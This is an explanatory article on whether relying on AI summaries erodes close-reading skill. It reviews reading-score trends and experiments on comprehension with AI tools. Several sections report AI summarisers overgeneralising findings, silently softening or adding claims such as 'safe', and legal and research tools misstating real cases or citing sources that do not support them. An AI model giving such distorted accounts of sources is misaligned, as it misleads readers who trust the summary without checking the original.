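# Does Delegating Close Reading to AI Weaken the Ability to Read Sources?

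## What close reading is and how its loss would be measured

Close reading means working out what a text says and implies from its exact words, structure and context, and being able to defend that reading from the text. Schools teach it mostly through poems and stories. Lawyers, historians and scientists do much the same with judgments, statutes, records and papers. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a long document has been able to get a summary or interpretation in seconds from a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. According to *PISA 2025 Results, Volume I*, a report on the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in the organisation's mostly rich member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

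Delegated reading means relying on an AI system for some or all of the work of reading a source, which here means the original text rather than an account of it. People who don't practise close reading may get worse at it or never learn it, and people who haven't read the source may be unable to tell whether the AI's account of it is right. The evidence on both worries is conflicting, partly because researchers have measured different things and described them all as effects on reading.

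Literary scholars use the term "close reading" more narrowly, for the analysis of "the complex interrelations and ambiguities of verbal and figurative components" in a work of culture. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* that these scholars also accept many reasonable readings of a poem. A court has to settle on one reading. In both settings, a reader whose interpretation is disputed has to be able to point to the words that support it.

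One word can change what a contract requires, as in this invented clause from a storage contract: "The Warehouse shall compensate the Customer for loss arising solely from the Warehouse's negligence." A fire destroys the customer's stock. The warehouse's staff had left a fire door open, and the customer had stored unlabelled solvent beside its goods. On the ordinary meaning of "solely", the warehouse owes nothing under this clause because the loss had two causes. But the customer has read only a fluent and nearly complete summary, and so expects to be paid: "The warehouse must compensate the customer for losses caused by the warehouse's negligence." A close reader would notice "solely" and look for another clause that divides the cost when both sides are at fault, or for a rule of law that limits this kind of exclusion.

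### Three levels of understanding

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, draws on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's influential 1988 model of reading comprehension, in which readers need to understand a text at three levels. The surface structure is the words and their grammatical relations. The textbase is the set of propositions the words express, each roughly one full idea. The situation model is the reader's mental picture of what the text describes. Readers build it by inference, connecting parts of the text with one another and with what they already knew.

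In the storage contract, the surface structure includes the word "solely" and its position before "from". The textbase contains two propositions, that the warehouse pays if its negligence caused the loss and that it pays only if nothing else did. The situation model contains the open door, the solvent and the question of who bears the cost. A reader who knows that fires often have more than one cause can also infer that the warehouse will rarely have to pay under this clause, which the contract does not state.

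A summary replaces the source's surface wording with its own and keeps only some of the propositions. The reader then builds a situation model from those. If the second proposition is missing, the model is still coherent and shows no sign of the gap. An AI system can also define terms, connect distant passages and explain what a clause means for the customer, and Kreijkes and colleagues accept that such help could support understanding at all three levels. But the reader still has to build the situation model, and can test it only against the source's exact wording.

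Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce mental work. People did it long before AI, with notes, calendars and search engines, and it need not be harmful. A lawyer who writes "solely: check for a clause on shared fault" in the margin has offloaded some remembering, but she picked out the word herself. If she works from an AI summary, she has offloaded that selection too. The difference matters because, according to a long-standing account of memory that Kreijkes and colleagues draw on, people recall material better when they have processed its meaning and implications. Kreijkes and colleagues warn that heavy dependence on a language model could leave learners passively receiving explanations, but they also describe the possibility that simpler wording frees effort for harder inferences. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

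### Four outcomes that studies measure

A claim that AI improves or damages reading can refer to any of four outcomes. The table lists what a study of each outcome requires. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average and the condition can explain a difference between them at the end.

| Outcome | What researchers compare | Study that can show it |
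|---|---|---|
| Quality of work done with AI (assisted performance) | Work that people produce with the AI available and work that others produce without it | Randomised trial that scores the task itself |
| Understanding of the text at hand | Answers about a text after the AI has gone, from people who studied it with or without AI | Randomised trial with a later test on the same text |
| Unaided performance on a new text | Readings of an unfamiliar text, without AI, by people who earlier practised with or without it | Randomised trial with a practice period and then a new text |
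| Skill after months or years | Unaided reading by the same people at several dates, against similar people who used AI less | Long trial, or a study that follows both groups over time |

The poetry experiment by Zhi and colleagues belongs in the first row because participants in its AI conditions wrote their answers with an AI interpretation on the screen. Kreijkes and colleagues measured the second outcome by testing 405 students in England on two passages three days after they had studied them. They also cite a review of earlier experiments which found that language models raised students' academic performance. The reviewers cautioned that the gain might reflect the quality of what the models wrote, because several of the studies let participants keep using the model during the assessment.

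A student may learn a history passage well from an AI explanation and be no better or worse at reading a new one. To measure a change in reading skill, researchers have to test everyone at the start, let one group practise with AI and the other without, take the AI away, and give both groups an unseen text of similar difficulty. They usually report the gap as an effect size, often Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a well-run study measures only the effect of the practice period, which may be an hour.

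People worry most about long-term skill, which is also the hardest outcome to study. Few researchers could keep a randomly chosen group of students away from chatbots for three years. Instead, researchers usually follow people who choose to use AI heavily and people who choose not to, but those two groups probably differed to begin with.

Only a test without the AI can show whether readers have lost skill, because assisted work can get worse for other reasons. If lawyers who work from AI summaries misjudge more contracts than lawyers who work from the contracts, the summaries may have omitted a word such as "solely". Or the lawyers may have checked too little because the tool is usually right, a habit that researchers call automation complacency. In either case, they might spot the word at once if they read the contract itself.

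Surveys have a different weakness in that they cannot show whether AI use causes lower scores. In the largest recent one, PISA 2025, students who never or almost never use AI to draft writing assignments scored 509 in science, against 481 for those who do so every day or almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Students who use AI to summarise assigned reading showed a similar pattern. The 28-point gap is adjusted for socio-economic status, but other explanations remain. Students who find reading hard have more reason to ask for a summary, so weak reading could just as easily lead to AI use as result from it. A student who cares little about school might both delegate the reading and score badly. The test also measured science rather than reading, and each student sat it once, so the scores cannot show that anyone's skill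 changed.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that, in the same survey, weekly users of AI for learning in general scored about the same as non-users, and frequent users who also learned at school to assess AI-generated information scored slightly higher. These results fit poorly with the idea that AI use is simply harmful. The higher scores don't show that AI helped either, since advantaged students reported such lessons more often.

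### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and not using it

A senior lawyer, a trainee and a tired student might all miss the word "solely" for different reasons. The lawyer used to catch such words but has lost the skill, which is called deskilling. The trainee has worked from summaries since her first week and never learned to look for such words. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it. The student could have found the word but did not try.

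Deskilling, never-skilling and lack of engagement each require different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier measurement of the same person. People who never learned the skill have no earlier peak to measure, so the researcher has to compare them with newcomers at the same stage who trained without the tool. The obvious test for lack of engagement is to give people time and a reason to try, then see whether their reading recovers.

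In practice the three are hard to separate. After trying two AI reading assistants in first-year university courses, the writing teacher Watkins feared in *No One is Talking About AI's Impact on Reading* that such tools would "deskill" students. Some of what he feared is never-skilling, because many first-year students are still learning to read closely. He did not measure skill, and his students' comments afterwards were largely about motive. They saw assigned reading as labour on the way to a grade. An English professor quoted by Washington State Magazine heard something similar when she assigned her class an article lamenting that students do not read. Her students said they had jobs and families and struggled to find the time.

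Effort affects test scores too. The share of "hasty" readers in PISA, who read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* also notes that students are less willing to work hard on school tests, particularly those that, like PISA, do not count towards a grade. Part of a fall in scores may therefore reflect lower effort rather than weaker reading ability.

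### Reading was declining before chatbots

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of representative samples of students, is the official measure of reading in American schools. In 2024 the average score of twelfth-graders (mostly aged 17 or 18) was three points lower than in 2019 and ten points lower than in 1992, the first year of the test, according to NAEP's *Lower average reading score in 2024 reflected in score declines*. About 32% scored below the level that NAEP calls Basic, 12 percentage points more than in 1992. The weakest readers' scores have fallen the most since 1992, with a drop of 24 points at the 10th percentile and no drop at the 90th.

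One set of questions in that test comes near to measuring close reading. Students read an essay in favour of plain writing, and 76% correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what a word meant in the essay. Only 15% got full credit when asked to write a critical evaluation of the essay and support it. The difference in format accounts for some of the gap, but the written question is much closer to defending a reading from the text.

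Chatbots can explain little of the long decline, because about seven of the ten points had been lost by 2019. Chalkbeat's *NAEP scores for class of 2024 show major declines* (2025) reports that the twelfth-graders took the test between January and March of 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Newer figures for younger students come from a separate NAEP series. NAEP's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025* reports that nine-year-olds gained four points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while thirteen-year-olds showed no significant change from 2023. The thirteen-year-olds still scored below the 2020 level and about the same as thirteen-year-olds did in 1971. Of these students, 14% read for fun almost every day, down from 35% in 1984, according to The Dallas Express' *Only 14% of 13-Year-Olds Read for Fun Daily as NAEP Scores Released*.

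The international figures are less reassuring about timing. Average reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012 and fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, with about half of that fall coming after 2022, as chatbots spread. American scores also fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, according to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026), although the OECD warns that low participation may have biased the American results. AI may have contributed to the recent drop, but so may many other factors the OECD lists, including more absence from school, more time on social media and a decline in the enjoyment of reading that was already visible between 2009 and 2018. The pandemic does not neatly explain the pattern either. Reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden, which kept its schools open in spring 2020, but did not change significantly in Costa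 Rica, which closed its schools for around 20 weeks.

Even before AI could summarise set texts, not all students read them. Many turned to Wikipedia or CliffsNotes, a series of study guides with plot summaries and ready-made analysis, according to Washington State Magazine. For such a student, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is another summary or no reading at all. An experiment that compares AI users with people who work through the whole source under supervision measures the loss to readers who would otherwise have read the source, and it will overstate the loss for everyone else.

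## What AI summaries leave out or change

A summary can mislead readers even if almost everything in it has a basis in the source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes "treated with or without metformin or basal insulin", two standard treatments. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's language model LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

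The summary omits the finding on body mass index, which would matter to a doctor whose patient also hoped to lose weight. It compresses two doses, a weekly schedule and the patients' other medicines into a single "treatment option". It also leaves out that the trial compared dulaglutide with a placebo for half a year. The trial therefore cannot show whether the drug works better than another or keeps working for five years, but the summary gives readers no reason to ask. Finally, it turns "was superior to placebo", a result for the young people in one trial, into "is an effective" option, a claim about young people with type 2 diabetes everywhere.

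The summary also removes an ambiguity. "With or without" leaves open whether the drug beat the placebo in each of those groups or only in all the patients combined. A close reader would check the results, but a reader of the summary would assume that the drug works whatever else the patient takes. The summary also adds the word "safe", though the trial's conclusion doesn't mention safety, and it would mislead even without that word.

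*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines AI summaries that silently soften, correct or avoid a claim in the source. Under its scoring rules, if a document says a study "proved" something, a faithful summary must say so just as strongly, even if the claim is false. A silent correction may help someone who wants to know about the world, but it is a problem for a historian or lawyer who needs to know what the document claims, since the false claim may be what she is looking for.

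### Overgeneralised science

To find out how often summaries broaden a conclusion, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category (such as "parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts had one, first when the models were simply asked for a summary and then when they were also told to avoid inaccuracies.

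| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Every model except Claude produced worse summaries when asked for accuracy. Claude's summaries overall did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers tune models on human ratings, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. They did not test this explanation.

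The researchers also compared the models with medical experts, who had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that this is a demanding comparison, because experts writing for other experts have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does. Their measure is also strict, because it counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, which in many cases would mislead nobody. They did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader version. The figures therefore measure how often models changed the scope of a claim, and the share of harmful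 changes must be smaller.

### Fabricated sources and misread ones

Judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up. These errors are easy to catch because anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. That check won't catch a real case that an AI system has misdescribed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts readily recognise fake cases and fake quotations, but describes misstatements of real cases as "trickier".

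Specialised legal tools can link to real documents and still give false or unsupported answers. These tools search a database and pass the documents they find to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal publishers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its links did lead to real documents. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) used a stricter definition, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. In spring 2024 they put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and scored the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

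Several of the errors were failures of close reading. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it cited a court as recognising the intellectual property of players in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Both cases exist, and the passage in the second uses almost the same words as the answer, so a lawyer has to notice whose claim it is to catch the error.

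Magesh and colleagues chose some questions to expose weaknesses, including 70 on points where the law had changed or varied from place to place, so the error rates they found don't represent everyday legal work. But the tools also erred often on general legal questions, such as those from practice bar exams. LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the test.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), a deliberately difficult test, measured the two kinds of error separately in newer models. It asked models for answers with citations, then checked whether the source cited for each claim existed as described and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the share of claims that failed each check when the questions were about research papers, and a claim could fail both.

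| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the faulty references, but many more of the unsupported claims remained, so a user who checks only that the sources exist will miss most of the errors. For example, one AI answer said a set of test questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but the questions in it must have answers that do not change over time.

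These rates would be too high as estimates for everyday use. Half the questions came from little-cited papers, and each conversation ran to three turns, so early mistakes could carry over into later answers. The models also could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they may have cited some papers without access to the full text. Another AI model did the scoring, although it agreed with human judges on 88% of the verdicts about content.

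Checking by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check about 120 claims from ten answers, which took around ten hours because the postgraduates had to understand the papers first. Few users will check this thoroughly. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links at all.

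### News answers and newer models

The largest study of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, found both omissions and changes. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they assessed. Gemini had such problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact.

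The 45% includes more than answers that misrepresented an article. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and that category includes answers that cited nothing. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Even so, they reported that the share of BBC-assessed answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

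More recent news tests are encouraging about whether chatbots repeat propaganda, which is a different point. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built queries around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can debunk a false story and still misstate an article it cites.

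*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI and human summaries. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on texts that included Chinese fiction, popular science and European Union law. Raters who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher. GPT's and Claude's summaries scored slightly higher than the human ones on coherence.

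The gaps on those scales are modest, and they may have narrowed further because all the companies have since released newer models. But the human advantage grew when Liu and colleagues used freshly written human summaries, which could not have been in any model's training data. They also warn that AI summaries often contain subtle distortions that automatic checks have trouble detecting, such as altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order.

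Smaller studies from the summer of 2026 had mixed results. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored AI summaries of clinical trials from one to three (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.71 for selective reporting but only 1.55 for unsupported claims, so in this sample additions were a bigger problem than one-sided selection. The sample was small, at 51 pairs of outputs.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is more favourable. In a test on papers about microbes and cancer, it found the best models accurate enough to trust in evidence reviews, with very few hallucinations. Extracting specified facts from a supplied paper is easier than deciding what matters in it, which may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The same models were poor at spotting contradictions within a paper. This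 matters for close reading because a summary may leave out a conflict between the abstract and the results that a careful reader would notice.

The 2026 studies suggest that AI systems now invent sources much less often when they can search, and that the best models make few errors when they extract facts from a text they are given. On open-ended summaries, they still fall somewhat short of good human writers.

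### Human summaries distort too

American judgments come with headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points written by an editor or court reporter. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the US Supreme Court refused to treat the headnote to an earlier decision as part of that decision, and added that the headnote had misinterpreted the decision's scope. A lawyer who relied on that headnote would have made much the same mistake as one who trusts a wrong AI summary today.

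Scientists overstate their own findings as well. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 108 already had a broad conclusion. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports a test in which a language model rated how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, its ratings were usually higher when it worked from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors tend to hedge more. The test covered one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, an AI system that can't get past a paywall will repeat the authors' exaggeration, and so will a scholar who reads only the abstract.

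Even the human advantage in faithfulness depends on what counts as an error. When Liu and colleagues judged summaries only against the source, human summaries of science papers scored below the models' average because the writers had added background information. When the researchers checked that information against outside sources, the human scores recovered.

For some readers, a good summary is better than a source they could not follow. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 Americans with no medical training three plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by experts. For three other reviews, the participants questioned a chatbot, which then wrote summaries based on their questions. They understood more from the chatbot's summaries. But everyone read the expert-written ones first, so practice may account for part of the gain, as may the extra time people spent on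 the subject while asking questions. Chan and colleagues also found that some ways of tailoring summaries to a reader increased the risk of invented claims and of reinforcing the reader's existing biases.

*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research, describes students with visual and hearing impairments who frequently use AI to help them read. It also cites an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people who were already good at comprehension understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details needed for a full understanding.

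## How AI help changes understanding of the text at hand

In the experiments so far, people who had only an AI summary understood less of a text than people who had the text itself. When the source stayed on screen beside the AI, the results were more mixed and depended on what the comparison group did and whether the AI was still available when researchers measured understanding.

### Reading a summary instead of the source

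The most direct comparison comes from Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 22 online and analysed results from 195 of them. Each participant read five passages from practice versions of the ACT, an American college admissions test, then answered ten multiple-choice questions on each passage without being able to look back at it. They read one passage without AI. For each of the others they had one of four tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4:

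- a summary, which replaced the passage
- an outline, which split the full passage into sections that the reader could open and close
- a tutor, which answered questions about the passage beside it
- a "Socratic" chatbot, which discussed the passage with the reader by asking questions

Etkin and colleagues predicted that the tools would help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. To test this, they divided the participants by their score on the passage without AI. The table shows each group's average share of correct answers. The last column averages the two groups, weighted by size.

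| Tool | Weaker readers (71) | Stronger readers (124) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44.9% | 82.5% | 69% |
| Summary | 55.4% | 66.5% | 62% |
| Outline | 60.0% | 72.4% | 68% |
| Tutor | 56.2% | 75.1% | 68% |
| Socratic chatbot | 63.0% | 76.3% | 71% |

The results seem to confirm the prediction for all four tools, but the way the researchers divided the participants exaggerates both effects. Ten questions measure reading ability only roughly. Some people fell into the weaker group because they guessed badly or disliked the passage, and they would probably have done better on the next one with or without AI, while some in the stronger group had been lucky and would probably have done worse. This regression to the mean would make a useless tool look helpful to weak readers and harmful to strong ones.

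The averages for everyone do not have this flaw. On average, the summary lowered scores by about six percentage points, while the other three tools made little difference.

Etkin and colleagues also divided participants by their earlier ACT or SAT scores, which avoids most of the problem. Among stronger readers, the average score fell from 76.5% without AI to 67.6% with the summary, an effect size of 0.35. It also fell from 66.2% to 61.5% among weaker readers and from 62.1% to 56.8% among people who had taken neither test, but these two drops were small enough to be due to chance. The finding that summaries help weaker readers therefore comes only from the first, less reliable analysis.

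The evidence for the Socratic chatbot is stronger. In the second analysis, weaker readers scored 71.7% with it, up from 66.2%, and people who had taken neither test scored 70.2%, up from 62.1%. The researchers made twelve comparisons of this kind, so one of these gains could be due to chance. The sample also included few people who struggle with reading, since even the weaker group tended to have admissions scores above the national average.

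The test questions covered the full passage, and even a skilled reader cannot answer a question about something the summary omitted. Part of the loss may therefore come from missing information rather than poorer thinking about what remained. The result is much the same for someone who needs to know what a source says.

### AI help with the source still on the screen

In the study by Kreijkes and colleagues, pupils could see the source while they studied. The pupils, aged 14 and 15 and from seven English schools, studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and the other on the Cuban Missile Crisis. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each and did not know that a test would follow. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model. For the other passage, one group took notes without AI, and a second group had both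 the chatbot and a notepad. Of the 405 pupils, 344 met the conditions for the analysis, such as completing both tests.

The test three days later had three parts. Literal questions asked for information stated in the passage. Comprehension questions tested the situation model by requiring pupils to connect parts of the passage or infer what it only implied. For free recall, pupils wrote down whatever they remembered. The table gives the average scores. Because every pupil used the chatbot alone for one passage, each group has its own score for AI alone.

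| Part of the test | First group: AI alone | First group: notes | Second group: AI alone | Second group: AI and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Literal questions (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better on every part of the test after taking notes than after using the chatbot. The effect sizes were 0.44 for literal questions, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Adding note-taking to chatbot use helped much less, with effect sizes of 0.13 for literal questions and 0.14 for comprehension, and made no difference to free recall. Pupils spent about a minute longer on the passage when they took notes, but the extra time did not explain the results.

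These scores do not show that the chatbot harmed understanding, because no group simply read the passage. Note-taking is an established way to learn from a text, so the chatbot could have helped pupils more than plain reading and still have led to lower scores than notes. Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group partly because they could not recruit enough pupils, and they acknowledge that including one would have improved the study. Practice may also have affected the results, since about half the pupils often or always took notes when studying, whereas only about 15% used AI that often.

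The gain from combining AI and notes was small, probably because many pupils copied from the chatbot. For about a quarter of those who had both tools, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers. For one in six, the figure was above 90%. Taking notes helps because readers have to decide what matters and put it in their own words, and pupils who pasted in the chatbot's answers did neither.

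Most pupils used the chatbot for more than avoiding work. About 90% asked at least once for more information or a deeper explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passage, so what they learned from these answers added little or nothing to their scores. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that notes may help pupils master a set text, while a chatbot encourages them to explore beyond it. Exploring this way requires some trust in the chatbot, and the pupils had plenty of it. Only six of their 4,929 messages questioned its reliability.

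The pupils' preferences did not match their results. In the group that compared the chatbot with taking notes, 42% preferred the chatbot, 27% preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or were unsure. They found the chatbot more enjoyable and less effortful, and rated it more helpful for understanding and learning the text, although they had learned more from taking notes. In the other group, half preferred combining the chatbot with notes, and 16% preferred the chatbot alone, most often because it did the work for them. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils may not know what helps them learn, and may undervalue methods that feel difficult.

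A smaller study found no clear benefit from the extra effort. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) tested ways to put AI comments in the margin of a document, beside the words they refer to. In the main experiment, 32 adults read six documents of about 500 words and added three comments to each, using a different method for each document. At one extreme, the AI summarized text the reader had selected, and at the other, the reader wrote the comment without AI. The methods in between included filling in blanks in an AI summary, answering a practice question from the AI and asking the AI a question.

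Two hours later, participants answered six multiple-choice questions on each document. The median score was 4 with AI summaries and 5 with every other method, including unaided notes. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This surprised Joshi and Vogel, who had expected methods that took more thought to produce better understanding. They again found no significant differences when they extended the gap to 24 hours or, separately, used graduate-level texts and a finer scoring scale.

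The result is weak evidence that the method makes no difference. An experiment with 32 people would often miss an effect as large as the one Kreijkes and colleagues found between notes and AI. The procedure also kept people reading, because they had to select text before the AI would summarise it. In a separate experiment with 30 people, Joshi and Vogel compared selecting text by hand with pressing a button that made the AI choose it. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly there either, but the AI tended to place its comments near the start of the document, whereas readers spread theirs more evenly. One participant thought the button would encourage people not to read the document at all.

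### Interpreting poems with AI

Of the experiments, Zhi and colleagues' comes closest to what literature teachers call close reading, and its results are the most favourable to AI. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and randomly assigned them to interpret poems without AI, with one AI interpretation, or with three. They chose Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", partly because readers without literary training could follow them.

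Everyone first read each poem alone. On the next page, they picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice, and a feature of style such as repetition or rhythm. For each, they explained in two or three sentences how it contributed to the poem's meaning. Participants in the AI groups did this with an interpretation by OpenAI's GPT-4o below or beside their work. Those with three interpretations saw one first and could click to see the others.

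The AI had received the same instructions as the participants, so they saw what was in effect a completed answer to the task. Two graders with degrees in English scored the participants' work. The table gives the average scores, along with the participants' ratings of how much they enjoyed each poem and how confident they felt about interpreting it.

| Measure | No AI | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations |
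|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of feature (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Quality of interpretation (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Quality of writing (1 to 5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

After adjustment for differences between the poems and the readers, one AI interpretation raised the quality of people's own interpretations by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, and three raised it by 0.59. These are large gains, and people benefited whether or not they had taken college humanities courses. The AI made much less difference to whether people chose a suitable word, line or feature. Noticing what matters in a poem is a large part of close reading, but most people could already do this without AI, so there was less room to improve.

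Verbatim copying explains some of the gain but not most of it. In the group given one AI interpretation, about 15% of responses were identical to the AI's, and these scored 3.56 on average. Excluding them lowers the group's average from 2.52 to about 2.3, still well above the 1.65 for people without AI. But some of the remaining responses closely paraphrased the AI's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the participants' own thinking.

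Participants said they had not used the AI at all for 55% of responses in the group with one interpretation and 47% in the group with three. Yet these responses, at 2.19 and 1.87, scored above those of people who were not given AI. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people may have learned what a good answer looks like from the example on the screen, even when they ignored its content. That is plausible, because a reader who has never written literary analysis may not already know. But people who chose to work alone may have been more capable or more motivated than the rest. Random assignment does not rule this out, because participants decided whether to use the AI.

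People who saw a single AI interpretation rated their appreciation, enjoyment and confidence higher than people without AI did, but only if they had taken no college humanities course. Seeing three interpretations brought no such benefit, and it lowered the confidence of readers who had taken such a course. Some participants felt that the AI had left them nothing to say, and one described it as "a threat that I had to do better than". In both AI groups, people whose responses were identical to the AI's scored highest but enjoyed the poems least.

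The higher scores measure assisted performance, so they can't show that anyone became a better reader. Two responses to "Love Poem", which compares love to a creek, illustrate this. The AI had chosen the phrase "dangerous banks" and explained it as a metaphor for risk at the boundaries of a relationship. One participant reworded this explanation and got 4 out of 5 for interpretation, the same score as the AI. Another did more close reading, choosing a different phrase, "every scruple", and explaining that love sweeps away doubt and careful thought as the water sweeps away objects. That response got 2.

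Zhi and colleagues deliberately left out a final test without AI, like the one *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used for reading comprehension, because they were interested in people who read for pleasure rather than to improve. Interpretation scores rose slightly from the first poem to the third, by 0.08 points, but practice alone could explain the rise. The figure also combines all three groups, and the AI groups could still see their interpretations.

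The AI may also have drawn attention away from the poems. People without AI had their cursor over the poem for 13.5% of their time on the task, compared with just under 10% in both AI groups. Cursor position is only a rough guide to attention, since people often read without moving the mouse. If the difference does reflect attention, people with AI wrote better interpretations while spending a smaller share of their time on the poem.

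### Learning about a topic without a set text

People often ask a chatbot about a subject without a particular source in mind. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) compared this with web search across seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from AI answers reported shallower knowledge than those who learned from search results, even when the core facts were the same. Adding web links to the AI answers did not remove the difference, which is less surprising given how few ChatGPT users say they open such links.

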